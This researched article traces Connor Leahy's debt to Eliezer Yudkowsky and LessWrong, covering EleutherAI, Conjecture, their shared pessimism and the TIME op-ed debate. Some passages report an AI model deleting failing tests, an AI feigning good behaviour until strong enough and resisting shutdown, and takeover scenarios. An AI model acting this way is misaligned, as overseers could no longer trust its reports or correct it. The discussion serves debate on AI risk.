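# Connor Leahy's intellectual debt to Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong

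## How Leahy came to AI risk, and what he values in Yudkowsky's writing

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and campaigner who thinks companies are on course to build an AI that could wipe out humanity. He says he got the core of that worry as a teenager from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who has argued about AI online since the 1990s. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, originally called the Singularity Institute. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Its founding texts are the Sequences, his long series of essays on how to reason.

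Both men are concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. They worry mainly about aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) and superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people in nearly every ability).

Leahy first drew attention in 2019, when as a student he tried to copy GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI had partly held back. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built large language models and gave them away. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, he traces the group to bored people on a chat server during the pandemic. He was also working as an engineer at Aleph Alpha. In March 2022 he, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London, which he led until 2026. He then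 moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. *Connor Leahy*, ControlAI's biography of him, lists his title as US Executive Director.

### The accelerationist phase and the blog post

Neither man started out as a pessimist. *The AI Doomers*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Last Invention, traces the argument over AI back to the Extropians, a circle of futurists that formed in the 1980s and met on an early internet mailing list. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to fall apart. They discussed Mars colonies, radical life extension, freezing the dead for later revival, and above all a superintelligence that would cure disease and solve every other problem. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI, was on the list, as were the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

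Yudkowsky joined at about 15 or 16. Max More, who co-founded the group, remembers him posting in the middle of the night so his parents would not find out. By his early twenties he was running the Singularity Institute and telling conference audiences that an AI able to rewrite its own code would produce all other inventions. He later concluded that nobody could control such a machine, and he now campaigns to stop anyone from building one.

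Leahy says in the episode that from about age 16 to 19 he was an accelerationist, someone who wants powerful AI built as fast as possible. He compares it to an emo phase and adds that Yudkowsky had one too. He wanted to help as many people as he could, and thought that if he worked out how intelligence functions and built some, he could use it to do science and cure all diseases. Then he came across a blog post in which Yudkowsky pointed out that something very smart would probably be hard to control. Leahy recalls thinking, "oh yeah, duh". He says other people describe this change of mind as a kind of trauma, but it wasn't for him.

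The episode's transcript does not label its speakers, so the attribution to Leahy is inferred. Two guests, Leahy and Nate Soares, take turns arguing for stopping AI. Soares is president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author. The speaker who describes his accelerationist phase goes on to say that he dropped everything else in his life when he saw a GPT model. That cannot be Soares, who had been at MIRI since 2014, years before the first GPT. It fits Leahy, whose public career starts with GPT-2.

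The dates also fit. Leahy gives his age as 31 in a 2026 interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, which puts the phase at roughly 2011 to 2014. LessWrong was then a few years old, and the Sequences were complete. He does not name the post, and the argument he remembers is so general that many of Yudkowsky's essays would match.

Yudkowsky's post convinced Leahy that AI was dangerous, but it didn't change his plans. He still assumed that AGI would not become a live issue until 2040 or 2050, which left time for a career and a family. OpenAI's GPT-2 changed his mind about the timeline and led him to work on the problem. The list of topics for his November 2020 appearance on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk supports his account that he had seen no urgency before. The list, which Thompson (2023) preserves in *Connor Leahy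 (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts*, has an entry saying that in 2017 Leahy thought deep learning was dead. (Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, the method behind GPT-2 and its successors.)

This recollection may not be reliable, since Leahy was describing something that had happened more than ten years before. He has also warned people about quoting his interviews. In a LessWrong reply collected in *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, he protests that he thinks out loud on podcasts and updates a lot. His earlier accounts also do not obviously give Yudkowsky the same role. The chapter list of The Gradient's *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment* (2022) places ten minutes on his excitement about GPT-2 before a chapter called "Discovering AI safety and alignment". Taken literally, that reverses the order he gave in 2025,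 but chapters follow the conversation, not chronology, so this is weak evidence that the two accounts conflict. The episode's reading list consists of Leahy's own essays and EleutherAI's projects, with nothing by Yudkowsky.

The 2020 podcast shows how much of the LessWrong vocabulary Leahy had absorbed by then. His hosts, Scarfe, Stenlake and Kilcher (2020), called it *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm*. The fire alarm is Yudkowsky's image, from a 2017 essay in which he argued that no alarm would ever sound to tell people that AGI was near. They also discussed Newcomb's paradox (how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice), the orthogonality thesis (that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal) and why an AI might resist being switched off, all of which LessWrong readers know well. But shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a debt to Yudkowsky in particular. Newcomb's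 paradox comes from academic philosophy, and according to the hosts' notes, Leahy described alignment as "philosophy with a deadline", which is Bostrom's phrase.

The evidence from June 2019 is better because Leahy wrote it at the time. On 6 June, in an essay called "GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker", Leahy (2019) announced that he had reproduced the full-size GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July. The project had taken him about 200 hours. The essay was about 11,000 words long, linked to several LessWrong posts, and asked anyone who thought he was wrong to contact him and explain why. Three people from OpenAI talked to him for an hour. He came away with a better opinion of them but still planned to publish.

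Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris argued that GPT-2 might well be harmless, but that somebody would one day build a model that was not, and researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. Leahy explained his reversal a week later in "The Hacker Learns to Trust". He wrote that he had expected suspicion and could not have imagined people from OpenAI or MIRI wanting to talk to him.

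Leahy gave up little, since his copy turned out to be weaker than the cut-down version OpenAI had already released, and he called the decision mostly symbolic. The decision is still the firmest evidence of influence from these early years, because it comes with a name, a date and a stated reason. The influence came from Yudkowsky's institute, however, and not from Yudkowsky himself. The argument that persuaded Leahy was about coordination, which means getting people, companies or states to hold back together when each would gain by going ahead alone. It had little to do with how an artificial mind might go wrong.

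### Yudkowsky as a teller of antimemes

Leahy has praised the intellectual standards of Yudkowsky's circle. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), host Spencer Greenberg brought up Yudkowsky's old "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked inside a computer and tried to talk another person into letting him out. Leahy said it was "almost cute how epistemically virtuous people were back then". He said they had looked for the hardest version of the problem, while companies in 2023 simply connected their systems to the internet.

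In the same interview, he separates "old school" arguments for AI risk from new ones. In the old kind, a robot stops you from switching it off because it cannot fetch your coffee once it is off. He still thinks this is a nice argument, but he now finds it easier to point to what companies and hobbyists are already doing.

Leahy's most distinctive praise for Yudkowsky came in 2022, when he told the podcaster Michaël Trazzi that Yudkowsky notices antimemes and finds ways to pass them on. The word comes from horror fiction by the writer qntm, where an antimeme is an idea that people cannot keep in their heads. Leahy insisted that real antimemes are not supernatural. He said most are just boring, so people forget them. Others are unflattering, and people are good at not learning things that make them look bad.

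Leahy said that people don't take in an antimeme if you state it outright, just as a psychologist would get nowhere by bluntly telling a patient what was wrong with him, because the patient's ego would get in the way. The idea has to be conveyed indirectly, through a fable, a story or a mood. Leahy thinks the early psychoanalysts were trying to do this, though he thinks they were wrong about almost everything. He reads the Sequences the same way. Part of them is plain explanation, but much is metaphor, and he compares their effect to that of a religious text. He meant that metaphors and stories reach people more deeply than facts do, not that anyone should worship the Sequences.

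This fits how Leahy thinks about ideas in general. He told Modern CTO that as a child he loved H. P. Lovecraft, whose characters go mad from reading forbidden books, and that he has come to think some ideas really do spread and cause harm like diseases. A meme, in Richard Dawkins's original sense, is an idea that copies itself from one mind to another. An antimeme is an idea that fails to spread this way, even if it is true, and Leahy thinks Yudkowsky has a gift for getting such ideas across.

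In late 2021 MIRI published long written dialogues between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff speeds, that is, whether AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it gradually or suddenly, and did not reach agreement. Leahy used the notion of an antimeme to explain why. He thought Christiano was trying to have a scientific conversation while Yudkowsky was trying to convey an antimeme and failing, because antimemes are very hard to convey. He thought the same difficulty caused much of the frustration Yudkowsky had shown over the years.

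Some LessWrong readers criticized how Leahy talked about antimemes. One complained that he kept mentioning them without saying what any of them were, and that announcing that important ideas exist but cannot be conveyed is "frustratingly unfalsifiable". Another suggested that the antimeme might be that most people are bad at working out the consequences of drastic plans, so they choose one that feels suitably serious, miss the side effects, and would do better to follow a simple rule. The first reader granted that this might be the antimeme in "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky's April 2022 post urging people to aim at improving humanity's odds, however low, but said it could not be the one in the dialogues, which were about something else. Nobody in the exchange identified that one. A third reader objected to the concept itself, arguing that boring, complicated, unusual and disturbing ideas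 may all fail to stick, but for quite different reasons.

The complaint is fair for the dialogues but not for "Death with Dignity". Leahy did say what he took "Death with Dignity" to be telling its readers, and the message was unflattering. It was that many people are not clever enough to be trusted with that kind of calculation. The antimeme reading also has a deeper problem, because it ignores the possibility that Christiano understood Yudkowsky perfectly well and disagreed. Leahy offered no test for this, such as whether Christiano could restate Yudkowsky's position to Yudkowsky's satisfaction, which would show that he understood it and still disagreed.

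Leahy's own history doesn't fit the theory well either. By his account, he first met the central idea, that a very smart machine would be hard to control, in an ordinary blog post that stated it plainly, without a fable, and he accepted it immediately. A LessWrong commenter suggested that "utilitarianism is intractable" is an antimeme only to utilitarians. If that is right, whether people resist an idea depends on what they already have invested, and Leahy, at nineteen and with no career in AI, had very little to protect.

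### What LessWrong gave him in practice

Leahy also used LessWrong to announce and staff his company, Conjecture. He and his co-founders announced it there and on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, on 8 April 2022. He told Trazzi that their only advertising for staff was one LessWrong post. By his account, about one application in three was really good, which he said never happens, and the company soon had more people it wanted to hire than money to pay them. The one-in-three figure is his own impression, given while he was looking for funders, but it is believable because few other places in 2022 gathered so many people who had already read about alignment and wanted to work on it.

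Conjecture also drew on people and money from outside LessWrong. According to *Conjecture* (2022), an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, most of the company's founders and early staff came from EleutherAI. Its investors were largely technology figures, including former GitHub head Nat Friedman, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Friedman had first approached Leahy because he admired EleutherAI's models.

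LessWrong also gave Leahy an audience that argued with him. One commenter on the 2022 interview suggested that each of his projects, whatever its stated purpose, had happened to raise his own standing, and that an alignment company was a bad place for that habit. The commenter later withdrew the remark as unkind to someone doing good work. Trazzi replied with a rough numerical estimate of EleutherAI's good and bad effects, measured in multiples of the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, and concluded that the group's net effect was plausibly positive. Leahy has continued to post on LessWrong about the limits of interpretability research (the study of what happens inside neural networks), his campaigning, and *The Compendium*, a long argument about AI risk that he wrote with four others.

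Leahy also had some direct contact with Yudkowsky. He said in 2022 that EleutherAI's members had noticed early on that language models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step, and had kept this quiet for a while because it made the models more capable. He believed he had shown Yudkowsky their draft about it before they published it, and named him as someone who might be able to confirm this.

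Leahy also thought LessWrong had a weakness, and he built EleutherAI partly to make up for it. Machine learning researchers tended to see alignment as an odd concern of a few people in Berkeley. At EleutherAI they met it among engineers who trained large models themselves and followed the field's own customs. By his count, five core members changed jobs as a direct result of the group, four of them to work on alignment. People in alignment had asked him why he needed big models when he could run his experiments on GPT-2. He thought they had missed how fast the technology was moving, though everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind could see it. He said most of what he knew that others did not came from building the models and staring at them very hard.

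## How far Leahy shares Yudkowsky's pessimism

Leahy shares three of Yudkowsky's pessimistic views in much the same form: he doubts that anyone will solve alignment in the time left, thinks humanity cannot recover from a first serious failure, and expects catastrophe as a result. A person could hold these views without thinking alignment is hard in principle, and on that question both men are more hopeful than their reputations suggest.

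In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, on LessWrong. In 2025 MIRI published a shorter case, *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### A solvable problem, and too little time

Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, and thinks that with it people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks. Most networks once used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds, but it worked badly in networks with many layers. Its replacement just turns negative numbers into zero and works much better, but researchers took decades to find and adopt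 it. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt to align a superintelligence to rely on ideas like the sigmoid rather than the simple ones that work.

He also sets a low bar for success, and would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks almost all the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to anything better.

Leahy took a similar view in 2022. He first told Trazzi that he disagreed with Yudkowsky because he thought the problem was solvable. Then he corrected himself, saying that Yudkowsky also thought it was solvable but doubted that anyone would solve it in time. Leahy said he mostly agreed with that too. He said that given a hundred years, "we would totally solve this", but he was less confident about five years with almost nobody working on it.

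He has since sounded less sure. In 2026 he told Modern CTO that if three generations of the greatest mathematicians, scientists and philosophers worked on making superintelligence safe, then "maybe" they would succeed. Three generations is a little under a hundred years, so he has gone from "totally" to "maybe" for about the same span. Both were spoken remarks, so the change may not mean much. In 2023 he sounded more hopeful about understanding neural networks, which is a smaller job than controlling a superintelligence. He told Clearer Thinking that the greatest physicists could probably work them out in ten years or so if they gave up string theory.

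His explanation in 2026 was that nobody understands intelligence itself. He said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has read far more than he ever will and is better at mathematics, yet fails at things he finds easy. In his view, no theory explains how to compare the two or properly accounts for how people use tools.

Yudkowsky thinks time is short because many groups will be able to build AGI soon after the first one can. The chips are widely available, and researchers keep publishing better methods. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the big developers held back, smaller ones would eventually catch up, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. A weak system could be as safe as a sponge, he says, but it would not stop others from building a powerful one.

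In 2022 he therefore thought that whoever first had an aligned AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He said he did not advocate this and had chosen it to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

In 2022 Leahy said Conjecture was planning as if AGI might be five years away, and that even a 30% chance of that would justify the plan. According to the description of Everlast AI's German video interview *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (October 2025), perhaps only 18 months remained before a point of no return. Both periods end in 2027, which suggests his expectations had hardly changed in three years, though the 30% was an illustration and a point of no return could come before AGI.

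### No second try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". Developers can learn from the failures of a weak AI, but they would not survive the first failure of one strong enough to kill everyone. They therefore have to train an AI while it is still weak and hope that its good behavior carries over when it is stronger. One reason it might not is that an AI could behave well to deceive its makers. It would do this only once it was clever enough, so tests on weaker versions could miss the problem entirely.

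Leahy put this argument briefly in 2022, saying that if a test of such a system blew up, it would already be too late. In 2026 he compared AI development to driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. The driver can stop, or go so slowly that the car could never go over the edge.

Starting with small steps may not be enough if Yudkowsky is right, and LessWrong readers debated this at length in the comments on *The Problem*. One defender of MIRI's position compared developing AI to a city raising a dragon. However much the keepers learn from the baby, their methods have to work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow. A critic agreed that no plan could remove all the risk, but asked why the methods would probably fail. The critic argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so the defender had to show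 that the change from weak to strong AI matters more than a change of country.

The defender replied with a hypothetical in which 24 things change. The developers spot 12 of them from early signs and foresee another six, but the remaining six surprise them. These numbers are made up, so they illustrate the worry but don't show that it is likely. The critic also quoted Christiano, who accepts that the first critical try has to succeed but denies that earlier experiments can teach nothing about it. That seems right, so the disagreement is about how much the experiments can teach. The defender thought the results were already discouraging, since Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had been deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code.

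### What they expect to happen

Yudkowsky concludes that on the present path AGI is almost certain to kill everyone. In his standard example, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins. The mixture builds microscopic machines, which spread through the air and kill everybody at once. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that building smarter-than-human AI this decade will cause "an unprecedented catastrophe".

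In 2022 Leahy was almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. "I expect to die," he told Trazzi. "I expect this not to work out." In June 2025 he said on the podcast The Great Simplification that extinction was what worried him most. If a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources, he said, he would expect it to win. In 2026 he said it was very hard to imagine things going well with billions of superintelligent systems that did not have people's interests at heart.

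Leahy did not give a probability in any of these statements. "I expect to die" suggests he put the chance of disaster above one half, but it does not show whether he was as certain as Yudkowsky. His 2026 wording is milder, though by then he spent his days talking to politicians and may have chosen his words to suit them.

The two men also imagine the end of the world differently. In 2023 Leahy told Clearer Thinking about AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The model listed steps toward a goal, the program carried out a web search or some other action, and the model used the results to decide what to do next. Its example goal was to make as much money as possible. Leahy thought AutoGPT was still too weak to be dangerous, but said he expected systems of this type to end the world.

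The host then asked for a concrete scenario. Leahy dislikes giving one, because listeners find a flawed detail and dismiss the whole argument, which he calls "futurist whack-a-mole". Instead he asked the host to imagine a thousand copies of an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with no conscience, all told to make as much money as possible. He thought they would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war, even if they never became smarter. In this respect Leahy is arguably more pessimistic than Yudkowsky, because his catastrophe requires a lot of human-level genius and some hacking and blackmail, but no new physics or biology.

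### The essay against "safe" superintelligence

In his 2026 LessWrong essay *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, Leahy rejects the plan for a careful company to build a safe artificial superintelligence (ASI) before anyone builds an unsafe one, even if alignment is solvable in principle. He grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody has a research plan that would produce a superintelligence they could control. To carry it out, they would have to learn a great deal about how to build intelligence. An uncontrolled superintelligence depends on the same knowledge and is far easier to build, so they would know how to build one of those first. They might then build it by accident, or someone might leave the project, or read its papers, and build it elsewhere.

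Leahy says nobody he knows who is pursuing such a plan has an answer to this. He concludes that a strongly enforced worldwide ban has to be in place before such a project begins. One reader summed up the alternatives as either perfect secrecy and control or a safe technology that had nothing in common with the unsafe kind.

A commenter objected that the essay gets the economics backwards, because anyone who builds an AI for a purpose has to make it do what they want. GPT-3.5 was much more useful than GPT-3 mainly because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. This is a good objection to the idea that companies will skip control to save money, but it is weaker against Leahy's main point, because a model can follow instructions well enough to sell and still behave differently when it is powerful enough to get away with it.

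Another commenter, who appears to work at a leading AI company, thought the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence as long as safe ones had most of the computing power. Others replied that attacking can take far fewer resources than defending, so an AI with little computing power might still help someone release smallpox. They also doubted that the safe systems would come first, the question Leahy had raised.

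Much of this follows *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky argued that one careful developer cannot stop the careless ones. Leahy's essay puts more weight on the danger from inside the careful project. He also rejects the solution Yudkowsky had in mind in 2022, a "pivotal action", which he calls a code word for a violent, unilateral one. He writes that anyone who tries to build superintelligence alone is "directly and openly threatening the world with violent conquest". By 2025 MIRI's position was closer to his. *The Problem* argued that the main way to avoid catastrophe was not to build superintelligence at all, at least until scientists agreed that it could be done safely.

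### Why he released language models anyway

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warned that even if Facebook's AI lab were stopped, "some eager open-source collaborative" might destroy the world a year later. He named no group, but EleutherAI was an obvious candidate. It had released the language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. EleutherAI says GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world.

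EleutherAI gave its reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a blog post that the software news site InfoQ (2021) credits to Leahy. He argued that important safety research needs large models, because some abilities appear only at scale. He was confident that models the size of GPT-3 could not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and had not led to disaster, so researchers could study them before more dangerous ones arrived. EleutherAI promised not to release a model with a quadrillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. But that was more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, so the promise did not limit what the group could release at the time.

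He also argued that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. OpenAI estimated its lead over imitators at about six months, and several companies had already built similar models. He thought trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile. He compared language models to Photoshop, saying that nobody had dealt with faked pictures by banning the software.

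The 99% figure is a guess, and it is more convincing for rich companies than for people who could not afford to train a model themselves, who gained most from EleutherAI's releases. Leahy also wrote that the most dangerous 1% of actors would probably cause over 99% of the harm. If so, it matters most whether any of them got a model from EleutherAI that they could not have got elsewhere, and he did not answer that question.

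Leahy's 2021 post and 2026 essay both start from the belief that knowledge of how to build AI cannot be contained once it exists. In 2021 he took this as a reason to release models, and in 2026 as a reason to ban the research. These positions can be consistent, because he thought GPT-3 was survivable and thinks superintelligence is not. But a policy of releasing models depends on someone noticing when they have become too dangerous to share, and by 2026 he was saying that nobody knows when that point is reached.

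In 2022 Leahy told Trazzi that publishing GPT-J may have been a mistake, though he did not think it was. He defended the release by citing other researchers' work, including a paper from David Bau's laboratory that used GPT-J to study how to find and edit the facts stored inside a model. Redwood Research, an alignment group, had used the GPT-Neo models. Training them had also taught him much of what he needed to start Conjecture.

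Leahy denied that EleutherAI wanted to publish everything. He said its members had made at least two advances before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. He believed he had shown Yudkowsky a draft about it. Conjecture went further and kept its research private by default, a policy he compared to wearing a seatbelt.

Some alignment researchers thought EleutherAI had sped up the field by drawing attention to large models. Leahy called this hindsight bias, arguing that the leading labs already understood what scale could do. In the LessWrong discussion *How harmful are improvements in AI*, someone speaking for EleutherAI added that its models were too far behind the best ones to bring AGI much closer.

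This addresses the models better than it addresses the people who learned to build them. Members of EleutherAI went on to start or help with other projects, including BLOOM, another large open model. Leahy said that some open-source groups had split off from EleutherAI, that they did believe in releasing their work by default, and that what they were making was not a good idea. He counted the people who moved into alignment because of EleutherAI, but a fair account would also include these groups.

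### Learning from models or from theory

MIRI had spent years on mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner should think and choose. One result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI hoped to understand intelligent agents well enough to design a safe one, whatever technology it ran on. This approach makes sense if the worst problems will not show up in experiments on weak systems.

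Leahy thought researchers would learn more from real models, and he told Trazzi that EleutherAI's members were not "just some dude talking about logical induction or whatever". He had learned from GPT-2 how much theory could miss. He told Modern CTO that earlier systems made sense to him because a program that practiced Go got better at Go. GPT-2's makers just gave it huge amounts of text, and it picked up grammar and facts nobody had set out to teach it, which he says no one predicted.

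In 2022 Leahy was hopeful about looking inside neural networks. He called it "completely wrong" to think of them as black boxes and said they were full of structure that people could study. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that the right approach would soon lead to an idea that made the whole problem less confusing, like the simple ideas in Yudkowsky's imaginary textbook.

Research into how AI models work was one of the main kinds of safety research Leahy had hoped to make possible by releasing EleutherAI's models, but his hopes did not last. In June 2023 he told Clearer Thinking that researchers had "basically no idea" how the models worked. In a talk at MIT that year he argued that such research would by default probably do more harm than good.

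## Desperate acts and state force: Death with Dignity and the 2023 TIME op-ed

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might decide that almost any act that could prevent this is justified. Yudkowsky has addressed this idea twice, in ways that can look contradictory. In "Death with Dignity" in April 2022, he told his readers not to try anything desperate, and in TIME in March 2023, he told governments to be ready to bomb data centers. Leahy defended "Death with Dignity" at length, but his view of the TIME op-ed is harder to establish.

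### What Yudkowsky meant by dignity

Yudkowsky posted "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, that nobody else was going to, and that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". Few people can keep working with odds like that, so he suggested they aim for something they could achieve. He called this goal dignity, and it meant bringing humanity closer to surviving, even if it died anyway.

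He also measured dignity in bits, as the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from one chance in a million to two in a million therefore adds as much dignity as going from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, even though it barely changes the probability. The logarithm rises whenever the probability does, so a perfect reasoner would rank plans in the same order whether the goal was dignity or survival, and the new goal only makes a difference to people who might otherwise give up or fool themselves.

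Much of the post is about people who fool themselves. An imaginary reader has a clever scheme and wants to act as if it will work, because if it doesn't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky replies that this person has stopped living in the real world. He says one improbable assumption might be worth making, but people then make a second and a third without counting. He thinks that in a field with so many unpleasant surprises, a plan that seems 40% likely to work has no real chance, and that such plans usually do harm.

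He then imagines asking people to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some immediately think of the insurance costs, the chance of getting caught and what would happen if everyone did it. Others count only the help to the poor as a "consequence" and treat everything else as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act's results decide whether it is right. Yudkowsky tells the second group not to be consequentialists. He describes himself as fairly safe to be around while the world ends, because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would save the world, and he thinks no such act would.

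The date confused some readers. At the end of the post someone asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky gives a teasing answer. A later comment, which he and Soares approved, explained that only the title and that answer were jokes.

### Leahy's defense and the TSMC test

When Trazzi asked him about the post in 2022, Leahy said the warning against desperate schemes was "the whole point". His example was that someone terrified of AI might decide to blow up TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Leahy said that anyone who reaches this conclusion has failed the test and should stop trying to calculate how to save the world. He thought people reach it because they feel bad, stop thinking carefully, and reason that "something must be done and this is something, so therefore it must be done".

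He then claimed that people who aim at dignity will reliably do more to save the world than people who aim at saving it. This makes some sense, since following a simple rule often works better than relying on a calculation you keep getting wrong. In the discussion under *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a reader who pointed to Leahy's interview put the advice more bluntly, saying that an act far outside normal behavior that looks bad to a lot of people probably is bad, so "default to 3⁄4 utilitarian".

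Leahy's other argument came from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying things and receiving a reward when it succeeds. If the reward comes only at the end of a hard task, the program may never reach it and so never learn. Its designers can add small rewards for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. Leahy thought dignity points did the same for people. He contrasted this with the attitude of a LessWrong user called AI_WAIFU, who had sworn at the post and called its goal tantamount to giving up. Leahy suggested that people like AI_WAIFU give no value to futures in which humanity loses, while he and Yudkowsky value them according to how close humanity came to winning, an approach he found much healthier.

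A well-known weakness of reward shaping is that a program may learn to collect the small rewards and neglect the task. A person could likewise collect dignity by looking principled. Yudkowsky's measure of dignity excludes this in principle, because only a real improvement in the odds counts, but nobody can tell whether a project has raised humanity's chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million.

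Other readers doubted that the idea would motivate anyone. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the terrible odds and the goal of improving them for the sake of argument, but called the phrase depressing. (An out is a card that can still win a losing hand.) A defender in the "60 seconds" discussion thought the attitude was old and natural, like that of soldiers who stop hoping for a miracle and resolve to fight to the last breath. Both are probably right about themselves, and Leahy's claim that the attitude is healthier probably holds for some people but not others.

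The TSMC test has a different problem. Leahy assumes that blowing up TSMC is a bad idea and uses that to sort good reasoners from bad ones, so someone who disagrees learns that they have failed, but not why. Yudkowsky's post gives part of the reason. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's lab would destroy the world about a year later. Destroying one chipmaker would presumably also cause some delay, while leaving everyone else free to continue and turning the public against anyone who warned about AI.

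### What Yudkowsky asked for in TIME

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leahy signed it, but Yudkowsky did not and explained why in an op-ed for TIME on 29 March. He respected the signatories and thought six months would be better than nothing, but believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and that nobody had a plan that would work if given six more months.

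The disagreement was more about tactics than about AI. One LessWrong commenter agreed with nearly all of the op-ed but still planned to sign the letter to build momentum, so Leahy's signature doesn't show that he thought a six-month pause was enough.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only for biology, but would have dropped the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

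Two passages in Yudkowsky's op-ed caused the controversy. In the first, he wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear war less than a breach of the halt, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing human extinction from AI mattered more than preventing all-out nuclear war, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

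### Was it a call for violence?

The op-ed came up at a White House press briefing, and a reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, compared the clip to a scene from the disaster satire *Don't Look Up*. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept developing advanced AI. One response in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) described the op-ed as a call for violence based on an abstract argument that most people did not accept.

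Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence on 30 March. He argued that all law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and police may shoot them if they try to escape. He added that treaties can lead to war or to sanctions that starve families. He had stated the possible harm openly so that critics could argue it was too great, and he thought it perverse to punish him for being frank. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thinks many local laws against new housing are wrong, for example, but he doesn't endorse shooting the city councilor who enforces them.

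The next day he wrote that he had not proposed nuclear strikes and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should bomb a dangerous data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. They should announce this well in advance, he argued, because countries can stumble into war when others have to guess what they will fight over.

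VICE did get this wrong, but Yudkowsky contributed to the misreading. Before the op-ed, he had described an imagined treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against a country that defied a ban. When a commenter on his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* brought up the quotation, Yudkowsky said he had forgotten it and had been picturing a world that had somehow survived, not proposing a policy. He took it back and apologized.

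The argument resumed in spring 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while Altman's family was inside. The attacker had posted about two dozen messages on the chat server of the campaign group PauseAI, where he found no support for violence. A few days later the podcaster Liron Shapira debated the op-ed with John Alioto, an AI engineer. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira said that the proposal involves force in only one scenario, in which somebody breaks the treaty. He thought it misleading to describe the whole proposal as a call for violence because of that scenario.

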